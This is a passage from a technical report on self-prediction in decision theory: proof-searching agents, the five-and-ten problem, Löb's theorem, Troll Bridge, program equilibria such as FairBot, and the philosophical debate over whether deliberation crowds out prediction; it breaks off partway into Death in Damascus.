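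Accuracy in the fixed-point sense can also be nearly useless. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), which doesn't assume that outcomes respond smoothly to forecasts, shows that a predictor can match the observed frequencies after its forecasts have taken effect and still have the largest possible average loss. For example, an event's probability might always equal the published forecast. Every forecast would then be correct on average, but a forecast of 50% would leave the outcome as uncertain as a coin toss, while one of 100% would make it certain.

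### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent may take a large box alone, or take both the large box and a small box that contains $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the large box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that the agent would take both.

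In Nozick's version, the large box is closed, so the agent doesn't learn the prediction before choosing. If the box is transparent, its contents reveal the prediction. The agent then needs a plan for each thing it might see, and there are four plans:

| Plan | If the large box is full | If it is empty | Prediction that would come true | Agent's winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take one | Takes only the large box | Takes only the large box | "Large box only" | $1,000,000 |
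| Always take both | Takes both | Takes both | "Both" | $1,000 |
| Conform | Takes only the large box | Takes both | Either | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Defy | Takes both | Takes only the large box | Neither | $1,001,000 or nothing |

The last column assumes that the predictor is right about the first three plans. It can't be right about the defiant agent, so the agent's winnings depend on which mistake the predictor makes. If the predictor leaves the box empty whenever it can't make a correct prediction, the agent proves it wrong by taking only the empty box.

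The predictor could avoid the mistake by predicting the agent's plan instead of its act. For example, it could fill the large box only if the agent would take that box alone on seeing it full. The predictor correctly concludes that the defiant agent would take both boxes, so it leaves the large one empty. The agent then takes only the empty box, but this doesn't contradict the prediction, which was about what the agent would do if the box were full.

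If the agent is a program that reads only the contents of the box and always finishes, the predictor can run it once on each of the two possible inputs to find out how it will respond. Prediction becomes difficult again if the agent also calculates what the predictor will do, because each may then have to simulate the other.

It also helps to let the predictor answer "undecided" and leave the box empty by default. The agent can still react to the empty box, but neither reaction makes "undecided" false. If agents always finish and read only the box, the predictor can give this answer only to the defiant ones. It can't do this for arbitrary programs, for the same reason that no halting decider can answer "undecided" only for paradoxical programs.

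Nozick added a third category for agents that choose at random. If the predictor expects the agent to decide by a random method such as a coin toss, it leaves the large box empty. The predictor doesn't have to foresee how the coin will land, only that the agent will toss it. Tossing a coin between two options surprises Scriven's predictor half the time, but under Nozick's rule it leaves the agent with less money on average than always taking both boxes. If the predictor is right about the toss, the agent gets nothing when the coin selects the large box alone and $1,000 when it selects both, for an average of $500. Always taking both would get it $1,000.

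The rule alone doesn't cover the defiant agent, because that agent doesn't toss a coin. But it shows how much a predictor gains if it can choose the categories. Even when a predictor can't tell whether an agent will take one box or both, it may be able to predict perfectly that the agent will choose at random.

### Halting within a time limit

Real agents have deadlines, and a deadline removes the original halting problem, because we can find out whether a program halts within t steps by running it for t steps. The remaining question is whether some general method could give the answer sooner.

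Suppose `quick(p, t)` correctly reports whether program p halts within t steps, and never takes more than t/2 steps itself. Consider:

```
hurry:
    answer = quick(own text, 1,000,000)
    if answer = "halts in time" then loop
    else stop
```

`quick` answers within 500,000 steps. If it answers that `hurry` halts in time, `hurry` loops. If it answers that `hurry` doesn't halt in time, `hurry` stops at once, with nearly 500,000 steps to spare. The answer is wrong either way, so `quick` can't exist. We don't need the factor of two, since the proof works whenever `quick` leaves enough steps for `hurry` to build its own text and act on the answer.

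A slower method avoids the contradiction. If it takes two million steps to answer, `hurry` is still running when the limit passes, so "doesn't halt in time" is correct. With a time limit, the diagonal construction therefore shows only that a decider can't always be fast.

### Lloyd's argument about decisions

In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) applies this to agents that make decisions. He treats an agent as a program that receives a description of a problem and answers yes or no. If it hasn't answered by a deadline, its silence counts as no. For example, a dog that hasn't decided to flee by the deadline has to fight.

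Lloyd uses a 1965 method of Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns. The deadline, T, is a number of steps that depends on the lengths of the program and the problem. A table has a row for each agent and a column for each problem, and each entry is the decision that the agent reaches on that problem by the deadline. If a general method could compute every entry within the deadline, some agent could use it to reverse each decision on the table's diagonal. That agent's decisions would match no row, but every agent has a row, so no such method exists. Hartmanis and Stearns showed that a machine can compute the reversed diagonal in roughly T² steps, so these decisions are predictable, but not always by the deadline.

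The same holds for an agent that answers questions about itself. Lloyd concludes that an agent can't in general find out what it will decide faster than it can decide, and that this is why people feel free even if their decisions are fully determined.

Lloyd's theorem shows that every general method of predicting decisions is sometimes slow. It doesn't support his claim that anyone who wants to predict our decisions must put in at least as much effort as we do on average, because it gives no information about the average or about any particular person. It also counts steps, not seconds, so a computer could still simulate someone's brain faster than the brain works and reach the decision first, as Lloyd himself imagines.

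Ismael objects that the appeal to computation is unnecessary. If you could simulate your own decision quickly, you would know the result before you decided, and could then do the opposite. A solution to the halting problem wouldn't prevent this. Her objection is correct for an agent that is willing to defy its own forecast. An agent that isn't willing to would accept the result, and her argument doesn't show why it couldn't get that result early. Lloyd's argument does, but only for a method that has to work for all agents and problems.

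### Shortcuts for particular agents

A predictor can predict one agent without a method that works for every agent. Suppose an agent adds the whole numbers from 1 to a billion and answers yes if the total is even. This takes the agent about a billion additions. A predictor that uses the formula n(n + 1)/2 gets the total, 500,000,000,500,000,000, in three arithmetic operations and predicts yes because the total is even.

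Lloyd's examples include shortcuts of this kind. A thermostat has two internal states, "too cold" and "OK", so anyone who knows its setting and the temperature can predict what it will do. He also recalls years of lunches with his wife at a restaurant in Santa Fe. He would study the menu for a long time, feel that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife always knew from his past orders what he would choose, while he was still studying the menu.

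An agent can use such shortcuts on itself. If Lloyd had kept a record of his lunches, he could have made the same prediction before opening the menu. But if he had ordered straight from the record, reading it would have been how he decided, and he would again have known his choice no sooner than he made it. An agent can therefore predict its choice early if it has a reliable shortcut but still decides by the longer process, and if learning the prediction doesn't change what it does.

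## Agents that search for proofs about their own actions

An agent that has its own source code and the code of its surroundings can treat a decision as a mathematical problem. The two programs determine what the agent will do and what it will get, so it can search for proofs about both before it acts. A statement it proves may be true only because the agent acts on the proof. This can lead the agent to make a bad choice, but it can also let two programs cooperate.

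### Choosing by proof

Let A stand for the agent's action and U for the utility it receives. The agent works in a formal theory T, such as Peano arithmetic, that can describe programs. For each available action a, it searches for a proof in T of "if A = a, then U = u" for some number u. Once it has found a proof for every action, it takes the action with the highest u.

In the five-and-ten problem, the agent can take either $5 or $10 from a table:

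```
world:
    if A = 5 then U = 5
    else U = 10
```

From this code alone, T proves "if A = 5, then U = 5" and "if A = 10, then U = 10". An agent that finds these two proofs takes $10.

The difficulty comes from how formal logic treats "if". A conditional is false only when its condition is true and its conclusion is false, so "If the agent takes $10, it gets nothing" is true whenever the agent takes $5. Someone comparing two actions wants to know what would happen under each, but a conditional whose condition is false gives no information about what would happen if the condition were true.

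### Löb's theorem

The notation □P means "T proves P", where T is a theory. Löb's theorem states that if T proves □P → P, then T proves P. In words, if a theory can prove that a statement is true if the theory proves it, then the theory can prove the statement.

T can prove □P → P only for statements P that it also proves, which is surprising because anyone who trusts T believes □P → P for every P. If P is "0 = 1", then □P → P means that T is consistent, so Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out.

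We can also derive Löb's theorem from Gödel's:

1. Suppose T proves □P → P. Let T′ be T with the extra axiom "P is false".
2. T′ proves that □P is false, which means that T does not prove P.
3. If T does not prove P, then T′ is consistent, because a contradiction in T′ would give a proof of P in T. T′ can follow this reasoning, so it proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, T′ is therefore inconsistent.
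5. So T proves P.

The theorem depends on how T expresses "T proves P". The usual conditions require T to prove, first, that its proofs can be combined and, second, that whenever it proves a statement, it also proves that the statement is provable. *Refinements of provability and consistency principles for the second incompleteness theorem* (2025) shows that a weaker form of the second condition is enough.

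### The five-and-ten problem, line by line

Let S be the statement "if A = 5, then U = 5, and if A = 10, then U = 0". Suppose the agent checks whether S has a proof before any other comparison of the two actions.

1. Suppose T proves S.
2. The agent finds the proof, compares 5 with 0 and takes $5.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
4. It doesn't take $10, so the second half of S is true because its condition is false.
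5. S is therefore true if T proves it. This reasoning uses only the code of the agent and the world, so T can carry it out and prove □S → S.
6. By Löb's theorem, T proves S.
7. The agent finds this proof and takes $5.

Everything T has proved is true, yet the agent gets $5 less than it could have. People who work on these agents call such a proof spurious. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* traces the mistake to a hidden rule, "if I can prove I will take $5, then I'll take $5". Under that rule, a proof that the agent will take $5 guarantees that it does, and Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists.

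Spurious proofs can make an action look worse than it is, but not better. If T proved that taking $5 yields $1,000, the agent would take $5, get $5 and show that T was wrong. A proof that understates an action's payoff isn't refuted this way, because it leads the agent to avoid that action.

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that the argument confuses "provable in T" with "found by this particular search". An agent that looks for S first seems to have an arbitrary flaw written into it. The objection is partly right, because an agent that chooses by proof can make this error but doesn't have to. If the agent finds the ordinary proofs first, it takes $10, and this can be proved in T by tracing the agent's run. S is then false, and a consistent T doesn't prove it.

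The agent can also make the error by accident. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* adds a long computation to the branch of the world that pays $10. The ordinary proof must work through that computation, but a spurious proof can skip it because the agent never reaches that branch, so the spurious proof may be much shorter. A programmer who sensibly tells the agent to start with the actions likely to have short proofs could therefore lead it to the wrong action.

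### Defying proofs about oneself

Vladimir Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) repairs the agent by adding a diagonal step. UDT (updateless decision theory) is a family of proposals in which an agent chooses as if it were setting its program's output everywhere the program runs. The agent uses its halting oracle only to find out whether T proves a given statement. The oracle can answer this because a search for a proof halts exactly when a proof exists.

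```
agent:
    if T proves "A is not a" for some action a, then do a
    for each action a, find a u such that T proves "if A = a, then U = u"
    do the action with the highest u
```

Slepnev calls the first line "playing chicken with the universe", and others call it the "chicken rule". This report calls it the "defiance rule". Vladimir Nesov, who shares credit for the model, had formulated the rule earlier that year as an instruction to immediately perform any action that implies an absurdity.

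In the five-and-ten problem, T proves "if A = 10, then U = 10" from the world's code. If T also proved "if A = 10, then U = 0", it would prove that the agent doesn't take $10. The defiance rule would then make the agent take $10, so T would have proved something false. If T is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, it therefore has no spurious proof here. The agent finds only the ordinary results and takes $10.

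Slepnev's own example is Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs the agent's code. T proves that taking only the large box yields $1,000,000 and that taking both yields $1,000. By the same argument, a sound T proves no other amounts, so the agent takes only the large box.

A sound T also can't prove in advance what the agent will do. A proof that it takes $10 would also prove that it doesn't take $5, and the agent would then take $5. Likewise, a proof that it takes $5 would lead it to take $10. The question is undecided in T, although the agent always acts.

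Someone who accepts that T is sound can work out, by the argument just given, that the agent takes $10. T can't prove this because it can't prove its own soundness. Like Ismael's box, the agent is instructed to do the opposite of any prediction it receives, but if T is sound, the agent never receives one. Even though the rule is never triggered, it prevents T from proving what the agent will choose, so T can't prove a conditional merely by refuting its condition.

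The agent gives up if T proves no result for some action. In the discussion below the post, Slepnev says that the model easily handles games between two identical programs with identical payoffs, but that he doesn't know how to approach unequal payoffs. Nesov at first thought that the rule was a general way to describe worlds in which the agent acts differently. He later found this less impressive, because replacing every copy of the agent in the world's code with an equivalent program that T can't analyse would have the same effect. That replacement requires finding all the copies, which is the hard part of the problem.

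### Searches with a length limit

A program without an oracle has to stop searching eventually, for example after checking all proofs of up to a million characters. T can then prove what the agent does by tracing its finite run. With the defiance rule, that proof must be longer than the agent's limit. If a proof within the limit ruled out some action, the agent would find it and take that action. T could prove this too, so T would be inconsistent. The same holds for the three-answer decider's `looper`. The agent's choice is now undecided only within its own search, and the argument requires T to be consistent but not necessarily sound.

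The search for proofs to defy must also allow longer proofs than the search for results. To refute "if A = 10, then U = 0", the agent combines the proof of that statement with the ordinary proof that $10 yields $10, and the combined proof is longer than either part. If a long computation in the world's code pushes the ordinary proof past the limit, the agent has nothing to combine, and the rule gives no protection against the spurious proof. Slepnev also dislikes length limits because the limit is a "magic constant" that nobody can derive from the world's program.

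The agent can also work without the rule if it collects every proof up to the limit and takes the action with the highest proven result. A spurious proof that taking the $10 yields nothing then does no harm, because the ordinary proof that it yields $10 gives a higher result. But this agent too must have found the ordinary proof to choose correctly.

### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* is an objection to agents of both kinds. He credits its results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge and gain 10 points, or stay where it is and gain nothing. If the agent crosses and T is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent loses 10 points. The agent takes the action with the highest proven score, and stays if it finds no proofs.

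If T is consistent, the bridge is safe. But the agent proves that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, and it doesn't cross. Let P be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose that T proves P and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if T proves that crossing is worth at least 0.
3. T then proves two incompatible results for crossing, so it proves that the agent doesn't cross.
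4. T can also verify that the agent found its proof and crossed. It is therefore inconsistent.
5. The troll blows up the bridge, so the agent gets −10.
6. So if T proves P, then P is true. T can carry out this reasoning, and by Löb's theorem it proves P.

Staying is certain to yield 0, so the agent stays. A commenter worried that Demski's version applies Löb's theorem inside an assumption, which isn't valid in general. Applying it to the whole conditional, as above, avoids the problem.

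Demski objects to the agent's reasoning, which treats crossing as something that would make arithmetic inconsistent. He doesn't object to the decision not to cross, since an agent that needs a proof before it takes a risk can't cross a bridge whose safety depends on T's consistency, which it can't prove.

The decision also looks wrong in his version with probabilities. The agent gives probability 0 to anything T refutes and otherwise takes the action with the highest expected value. If crossing has probability 0, its expected value "given that I cross" is undefined, and a defiance rule makes the agent cross. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of that rule. Suppose T proves that crossing yields −10, and the agent crosses anyway. Expected value can't have been the reason, so the rule must have applied, and the bridge blows up. By Löb's theorem, the agent is certain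 that crossing leads to an explosion. It would give up the 10 points even if an explosion took away only a millionth of a point.

Learning from experience may not help. Many learning agents occasionally try a random action, and Demski argues that this is closely related to the defiance rule, since both ensure that no action is ruled out beforehand. A troll can punish random crossings too. Demski also claims that an agent based on logical induction could cross safely many times, then find the proof and stop crossing for good, but he doesn't give the argument for this in the post.

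Such an agent needs some protection from the five-and-ten problem, which also occurs without proofs. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a trader who bets heavily that an action would turn out badly. The agent believes the resulting prices and avoids the action. Because the bet was conditional on the action, it is called off, and the trader can bet the same money again in the next round. If the agent sometimes tried the action at random, the trader would lose its bets, but the troll would regain its opportunity.

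### Replies to Troll Bridge

Some readers find the agent's reasoning sane, because it would cross only if it had proved that crossing is a good idea. That would require a proof of its own consistency, which only an inconsistent theory has. Demski is willing to consider this defence for agents that demand proof, but not for the agent that weighs probabilities. He compares that agent to a chess player who sees a way to force checkmate by putting the queen in danger. The player reasons that only weak players endanger their queen, that a weak player would bungle the checkmate, and that the move is therefore bad. This worry would be reasonable if the player had independent evidence of playing badly that day, but it is circular when the only evidence is the move itself.

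Another commenter points out that the proof fails if the agent crosses by default when it finds no proofs. Demski answers that the troll could then blow up the bridge whenever the agent acts by default. He adds that whether an agent acts sensibly shouldn't depend on such an arbitrary line of code.

A limited reasoner might cross because it never finds the proof, or because it decides to stop thinking before it does. But the proof is short, so an agent that stops early enough to miss it may also miss most of what it needs to know. Demski prefers an agent that learns from experience what each action leads to, and keeps those expectations even where they conflict with a proof. He concedes that this gives up the principle that expectations should respect logical implication, but thinks any solution must do something similar.

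One could also call Troll Bridge unfair. In the interview *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Daniel Filan observes that any decision theory looks bad if someone punishes agents for using it. Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, replies that most people in the field want rewards to depend on what an agent does and not on which theory it runs, though he doubts that this condition is sufficient. By this standard the logical version of Troll Bridge is fair, since the outcome depends only on whether the agent crosses and on a fixed fact about T. The probabilistic version, which shows the agent making a mistake that lowers its reward, is easier to dismiss because its fairness is more doubtful: the troll checks why the agent crosses. The defiance rule still succeeds in the five-and-ten problem, but the two versions together make it hard to regard the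 rule as a general account of what would happen if the agent acted otherwise.

### Programs that cooperate by proof

Löb's theorem can also confirm a statement that the agent has good reason to want to be true. Suppose two players each choose between keeping $1 and giving the other player $3. If both give, each gets $3, and if both keep, each gets $1. Each player is $1 better off keeping the $1, whatever the other does. This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, with giving as cooperation and keeping as defection.

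Suppose each player submits a program that reads the other's program and then chooses. In the 1980s, R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each described a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two copies of this program cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting a different program, so the pair is a program equilibrium. This cooperation is fragile, because a single extra space in one of the texts makes both programs defect.

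Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study a program that depends on what the opponent does and not on how its text looks. They call it FairBot:

```
FairBot(opponent):
    if T proves "opponent cooperates with FairBot" then cooperate
    else defect
```

If T is sound, no program can exploit FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. This is not obvious, because each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other does, so one might expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Let F be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and G be "the second cooperates with the first".

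1. If T proves G, the first program finds the proof and cooperates, so □G → F. Likewise, □F → G.
2. A proof of "F and G" yields a proof of each part. So if T proves "F and G", then F and G are both true.
3. T can verify this from the two programs, so by Löb's theorem it proves "F and G".
4. Each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, and cooperates.

Neither program has to wait for the other's search to end, because the proof relies on what each program does once it finds a proof and doesn't trace the search. The two programs can be written in different languages and can even use theories that contradict each other, provided the theories share a part strong enough for the argument.

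The logic is the same as in the five-and-ten problem. This proof doesn't depend on what "cooperate" and "defect" mean, so two programs that each defect if they can prove the other defects, and otherwise cooperate, will both defect. Filan compares the effect to a self-fulfilling prophecy. The programmer determines the outcome by choosing what the program tries to prove.

FairBot also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, although it could safely defect against them. Barasz and colleagues correct this with PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot searches for this proof in a stronger theory, T plus the axiom that T is consistent. It needs the axiom to recognize that FairBot meets this condition. FairBot defects against a program that always defects because T has no proof that the program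 cooperates, and T alone can't prove that no such proof exists. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, and defects against programs that always cooperate.

As stated, these programs need an oracle, but versions with a limit on proof length also work. Critch (2016) proved a form of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Two FairBots with limits on proof length therefore cooperate if both limits are large enough, even if the limits differ. *Math for AI safety* reports that researchers have formalised this kind of game in Lean 4, with an automated system that writes the proofs of cooperation for pairs of programs.

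Players may not reach a cooperative equilibrium even when one exists. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium. Oesterheld also mentions a lopsided arrangement in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. With the payoffs above, the first gets $1.80 on average and the second $3.40. The first player accepts this because the alternative is mutual defection, which pays $1.

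### Programs that simulate each other

A program could also run its opponent and copy the result. If two such programs play each other, neither finishes, because each run starts another. A reflective oracle could end the regress, but according to Filan the outcome would depend on which oracle the programs used.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids the regress by sometimes acting without looking:

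```
copier(opponent):
    with probability e, cooperate
    otherwise run opponent on copier and do what it does
```

When two copiers meet, the chain of simulations ends when one of them takes the first branch, which eventually happens with probability 1. If e is 1%, the chain contains 100 programs on average. The last one cooperates, and every program above it copies that move, so both players always cooperate. Oesterheld likens this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

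Against a program that always defects, the copier cooperates 1% of the time. The defector gets $1.03 on average, but would get $3 by cooperating. As with FairBot, the programmer has to choose the good outcome in advance, because two copies would always defect if the copier's first branch defected instead of cooperating.

Programs that cooperate by simulating each other don't rely on Löb's theorem. Their chain of simulations must end in an action to copy, which a proof of cooperation doesn't need. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that a simulating copier and a proof-searching FairBot still cooperate with each other.

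The simple copier fails with three players. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − e, every simulation starts an average of 2 − 2e new ones, or 1.98 when e = 1%, so the number of simulations tends to grow without end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by giving all players the same sequence of random numbers. The sequence determines how many levels of nested simulation a program may run, and each program passes a shortened sequence to its simulated opponents, so they always have fewer levels left.

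With shared random numbers, programs of this kind can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the payoff the others could limit that player to. Without shared random numbers, programs that only simulate cannot sustain some of these outcomes. Oesterheld explains that two players may need to punish a third at the same time, but if their random numbers differ, one player's simulation may show the third defecting while the other's doesn't.

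Private random numbers can cause problems even when shared ones are available, so Cooper and colleagues want their programs to detect when an opponent's choice depends on the private numbers. Rice's theorem rules out a general test for this, so their programs instead check whether the opponent reads the private numbers at all, which is a property of how the opponent runs.

Simulation is also more practical when an opponent is a large neural network, because running the network is easy, while proving anything about its output may be impossible. Oesterheld and Filan both regard the results about proofs as a model of agents with good beliefs about each other, but Filan says he doesn't know whether anything like Löb's theorem holds for such beliefs.

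Most programs written for actual contests have not searched for proofs. Oesterheld recalls that in an early tournament many entries searched the opponent's text for particular words, and that the winner contained such words but defected anyway. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models wrote the programs for repeated games of this kind. Those programs parse the opponent's code and adapt to it, which is far more elaborate than those word searches but still closer to them than to a proof.

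## Whether a deliberating agent should predict its own choice

If its theory is sound, an agent with the defiance rule never finds a proof of its action before it acts. Philosophers have a similar dispute about agents that rely on probabilities instead of proofs. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that while you are still deciding between red and white wine, you can't think it 70% likely that you will choose red. Levi's slogan for this view is "deliberation crowds out prediction".

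Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes the weak thesis that an agent doesn't assign probability 0 or 1 to any of the acts it is choosing between from the strong thesis that it assigns them no probabilities at all. Levi defends the strong thesis only for the choice an agent is making now. He allows the agent to assign probabilities to its later choices, and other people can assign probabilities to its present one.

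### Betting on one's own acts

Philosophers often measure probabilities with bets, similar to how a logical inductor expresses them as prices. Your betting rate for an event is the price at which you would either buy or sell a bet on it, divided by the prize.

Spohn argued in 1977 that nobody has a betting rate for an act they are choosing. To adapt Rabinowicz's reconstruction, suppose an agent prefers driving to taking the train, but would take the train for any gain above $4. It is offered a bet that costs $10 and pays $15 if it takes the train. The net gain is $5, so the agent should accept the bet and take the train. A bet that costs $4 and pays $6 has the same betting rate, two thirds, but the net gain is only $2, so the agent should decline it and drive. The agent's response depends on the net gain, not the rate. It therefore has no betting rate for taking the train, and if probabilities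 are betting rates, it assigns no probability to taking the train either.

Levi supposes that an agent assigns probabilities to two acts, A and B, and prefers A. The agent is offered a bet that costs $10 and pays $10 if it does A. It loses nothing by taking the bet and doing A, so it seems willing to bet on A at a rate of 1. Its probability must then be 1 for A and 0 for B. Levi holds that an act the agent is certain not to do isn't an available option. Only rational acts would then be available, so the principles of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. He concludes that the agent can't have assigned the probabilities.

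Rabinowicz replies that both arguments assume the agent is certain to do the act once it has bet on it. If the agent has any doubt that it will do A, it shouldn't pay $10 for a bet that returns at most $10. It may be willing to bet and do A together without being willing to bet. Similarly, a driver behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but shouldn't accelerate if they might not change lanes.

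Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, adds that a rational agent may doubt its own rationality. Even if it is certain that it will choose rationally, it may not yet have worked out which act is rational. He also notes that someone who is certain to choose red wine can still choose white. Levi had already limited his claim in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, which Hájek quotes at length. Levi's argument shows only that an agent's probabilities for its own choices are incompatible with principles of choice that sometimes rule out an available act, not that those probabilities are incoherent in themselves.

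A better version of the betting argument is that an offer to bet on an act gives the agent a new reason to do it, and so changes the probability that the bet was supposed to measure. Rabinowicz accepts this, but infers only that bets are the wrong way to measure the probability, which may still exist. In *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002), James Joyce likewise blames a flawed model of how to measure belief. In *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* (2018), Yang Liu and Huw Price find that the strong thesis holds if we define probabilities through bets, as Frank Ramsey did, but that we can trivially extend the definition so that the thesis fails.

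Rabinowicz also describes a bet that gives the agent no reason to do the act. The agent agrees to a price of $6 for a bet that pays $10 if it does the act, but the other party decides later whether the agent must buy or sell the bet. If the agent's probability for the act is 70%, it gains $1 on average as the buyer and loses $1 as the seller. If it has no idea which role it will get and wants to avoid an expected loss in either, it accepts only if its probability is exactly 60%. Rabinowicz admits that agents rarely know so little about which role they will get, and that under Levi's rule for such cases the agent would refuse the deal.

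Spohn's simpler argument is that probabilities for one's own acts are useless. To choose between the train and the car, an agent needs to know how likely it is to arrive on time with each, but not how likely it is to take the train. Rabinowicz answers that an agent could still use such probabilities to avoid wasting time on options it will almost certainly reject. Even if they were useless, that would be no reason to discard a probability the agent had before it began deliberating.

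### Choices that can't be their own reasons

In *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice* (1999), Gaifman argues against self-prediction without relying on bets. In his first example, Adam can take one box containing $10 or two boxes containing $10 each. Mr. Z., who is trustworthy and reasons perfectly, promises Adam another $100 if he chooses irrationally.

Taking one box looks irrational, so Adam considers doing so for the bonus. But if he expects the bonus, taking one box is a rational way to get $110, so he won't get the bonus. The same problem arises if he takes both boxes for the bonus, because expecting a choice to earn the bonus makes that choice rational.

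Gaifman concludes that the promise can't give Adam a reason to choose either option, so he should ignore it and take the $20. Adam could still win the bonus by choosing one box on a whim, but he can't plan to win it. The problem has the same form as the liar paradox, except that Mr. Z.'s condition is either true or false once Adam has chosen.

In a second example, which involves evidence, Clive asks Eve for a loan. Lending is worth 13 points to Eve if he repays with interest, 7 if he repays without interest and −16 if he doesn't repay. Refusing is worth 0. Cassandra, an expert on people's behaviour, is pessimistic about Clive but predicts that Eve will lend him the money anyway.

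| | Repays with interest | Repays without interest | Doesn't repay | Average value of lending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eve's own probabilities | 70% | 20% | 10% | 8.9 |
| Cassandra's probabilities | 20% | 30% | 50% | −3.3 |
| Mixture with 80% weight on Cassandra | 30% | 28% | 42% | −0.86 |
| Mixture with 70% weight on Cassandra | 35% | 27% | 38% | 0.36 |

Eve gives Cassandra's probabilities a weight of 80% because of Cassandra's good record, which means Eve should refuse. But refusing would make Cassandra's prediction about Eve false and lower that weight to 70%, so Eve should lend. Lending would make the prediction true and raise the weight again, so Eve should refuse.

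Gaifman avoids the circularity by ruling that Eve can't both base her choice on Cassandra's advice and use that choice as evidence of how good the advice is. Eve should therefore ignore the prediction about herself and refuse. His general principle is that an agent's reasons for choosing an act may refer to the act but not to the choosing of it. He makes an exception for signals to other people, such as meeting a friend at the airport so that she knows you came.

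An estimate of how likely you are to choose an act is about the choice itself, so it can't be one of your reasons for making it. You can still use some predictions. If you have settled on a rule for choosing and a friend who calculates faster tells you the result, you can accept it and skip the calculation. You can also give probabilities for a coin toss that will determine what you do, because you have already chosen to toss the coin. Gaifman considers probabilities for your own acts harmless if they don't affect your deliberation, so his principle limits how you may use them more than whether you may have them.

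### Gaps while the agent makes up its mind

Hájek thinks withholding these probabilities has serious drawbacks. An agent that is still deliberating is uncertain about what it will do, and probability is our best theory of uncertainty. Suppose this morning you thought it 50% likely that you would choose red wine tonight. If the strong thesis is true, you lose this probability when you start deliberating and gain a new one when you finish, and neither change has to come from new evidence.

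The gap also extends to events that depend on your choice. Suppose you are choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and your wife will worry if and only if you go to Iraq. You then can't say how likely she is to worry, because the answer would also be your probability of going to Iraq. Hájek adds that even while you deliberate, it seems obvious that you are more likely to order red wine than to order red wine followed by port, and less likely still to order a shot of petrol.

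Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that such gaps are common. In their example, Miss Marple was 75% confident until lunch that the butler did it, but she has since found new evidence and is still thinking it over. Her old figure is out of date and she has no new one yet, so it would be misleading to report that she is 75% confident. Someone deliberating is in the same position about their own next act.

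Marple's gap would disappear if she could think instantly, but Liu and Price argue that deliberation also creates a deeper gap, which faster thinking wouldn't close. They rely on the philosopher Richard Moran's account of how we know our own minds. If someone asks whether you believe it will rain, you usually think about the weather, not about yourself. Similarly, you answer "What am I going to do?" by considering what to do. Suppose a guesthouse owner asks whether you will have toast today, and then whether you expect to order it. While you are deciding, you can answer the second question only by answering the first, though someone else could predict your order from your past breakfasts.

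You do learn something about your future by making a decision, but *Prediction and Decision* (2026) describes this knowledge as based on your reasons for acting rather than on evidence about what is likely. Suppose, by contrast, that neuroscientists have put a chip in your brain and tell you that it will send you for a walk at lunchtime. If you believe them, you can predict the walk without having decided to take it.

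Hájek has a good reply to the claim that a deliberating agent lacks evidence about its choice. The agent can look at its past choices, as an observer can, and may also notice a slight inclination that nobody else can detect. But Liu and Price can allow an agent to keep track of such inclinations. Joyce does so in his model, which treats intentions as beliefs that help to make themselves true, and which the agent revises as it deliberates. Yet Joyce also writes that the inference "I am likely (unlikely) to A, so I should A" is always fallacious. Liu and Price conclude that Joyce and Levi largely agree, since neither lets an agent choose an act because the agent is likely to do it.

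This removes much of the dispute, though perhaps not all of it. Katia Vavova, in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), objects that Hájek refutes some poor arguments but overlooks the most plausible version of the thesis and the puzzle behind it. Joyce's rule is also easiest to accept when the probability of an act doesn't affect whether the act is a good idea, as in choosing a wine, but in some cases it does.

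### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper published the best-known case in 1978. An agent can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo. Death has already chosen a city to wait in, based on a prediction of where the agent will be. Suppose that he predicts correctly 90% of the time, whichever city the agent chooses, and that survival is worth 10 points:

| | Death waits in Aleppo | Death waits in Damascus |
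|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 10 |
| Stay in Damascus | 10 | 0 |

Causal decision theory values an act by what it can bring about. The agent can't affect where Death is waiting, so the theory uses the same probability for his location when it values each act. That probability depends on the agent's forecast of its own choice. If p is its probability of going to Aleppo, the probability that Death is in Aleppo is

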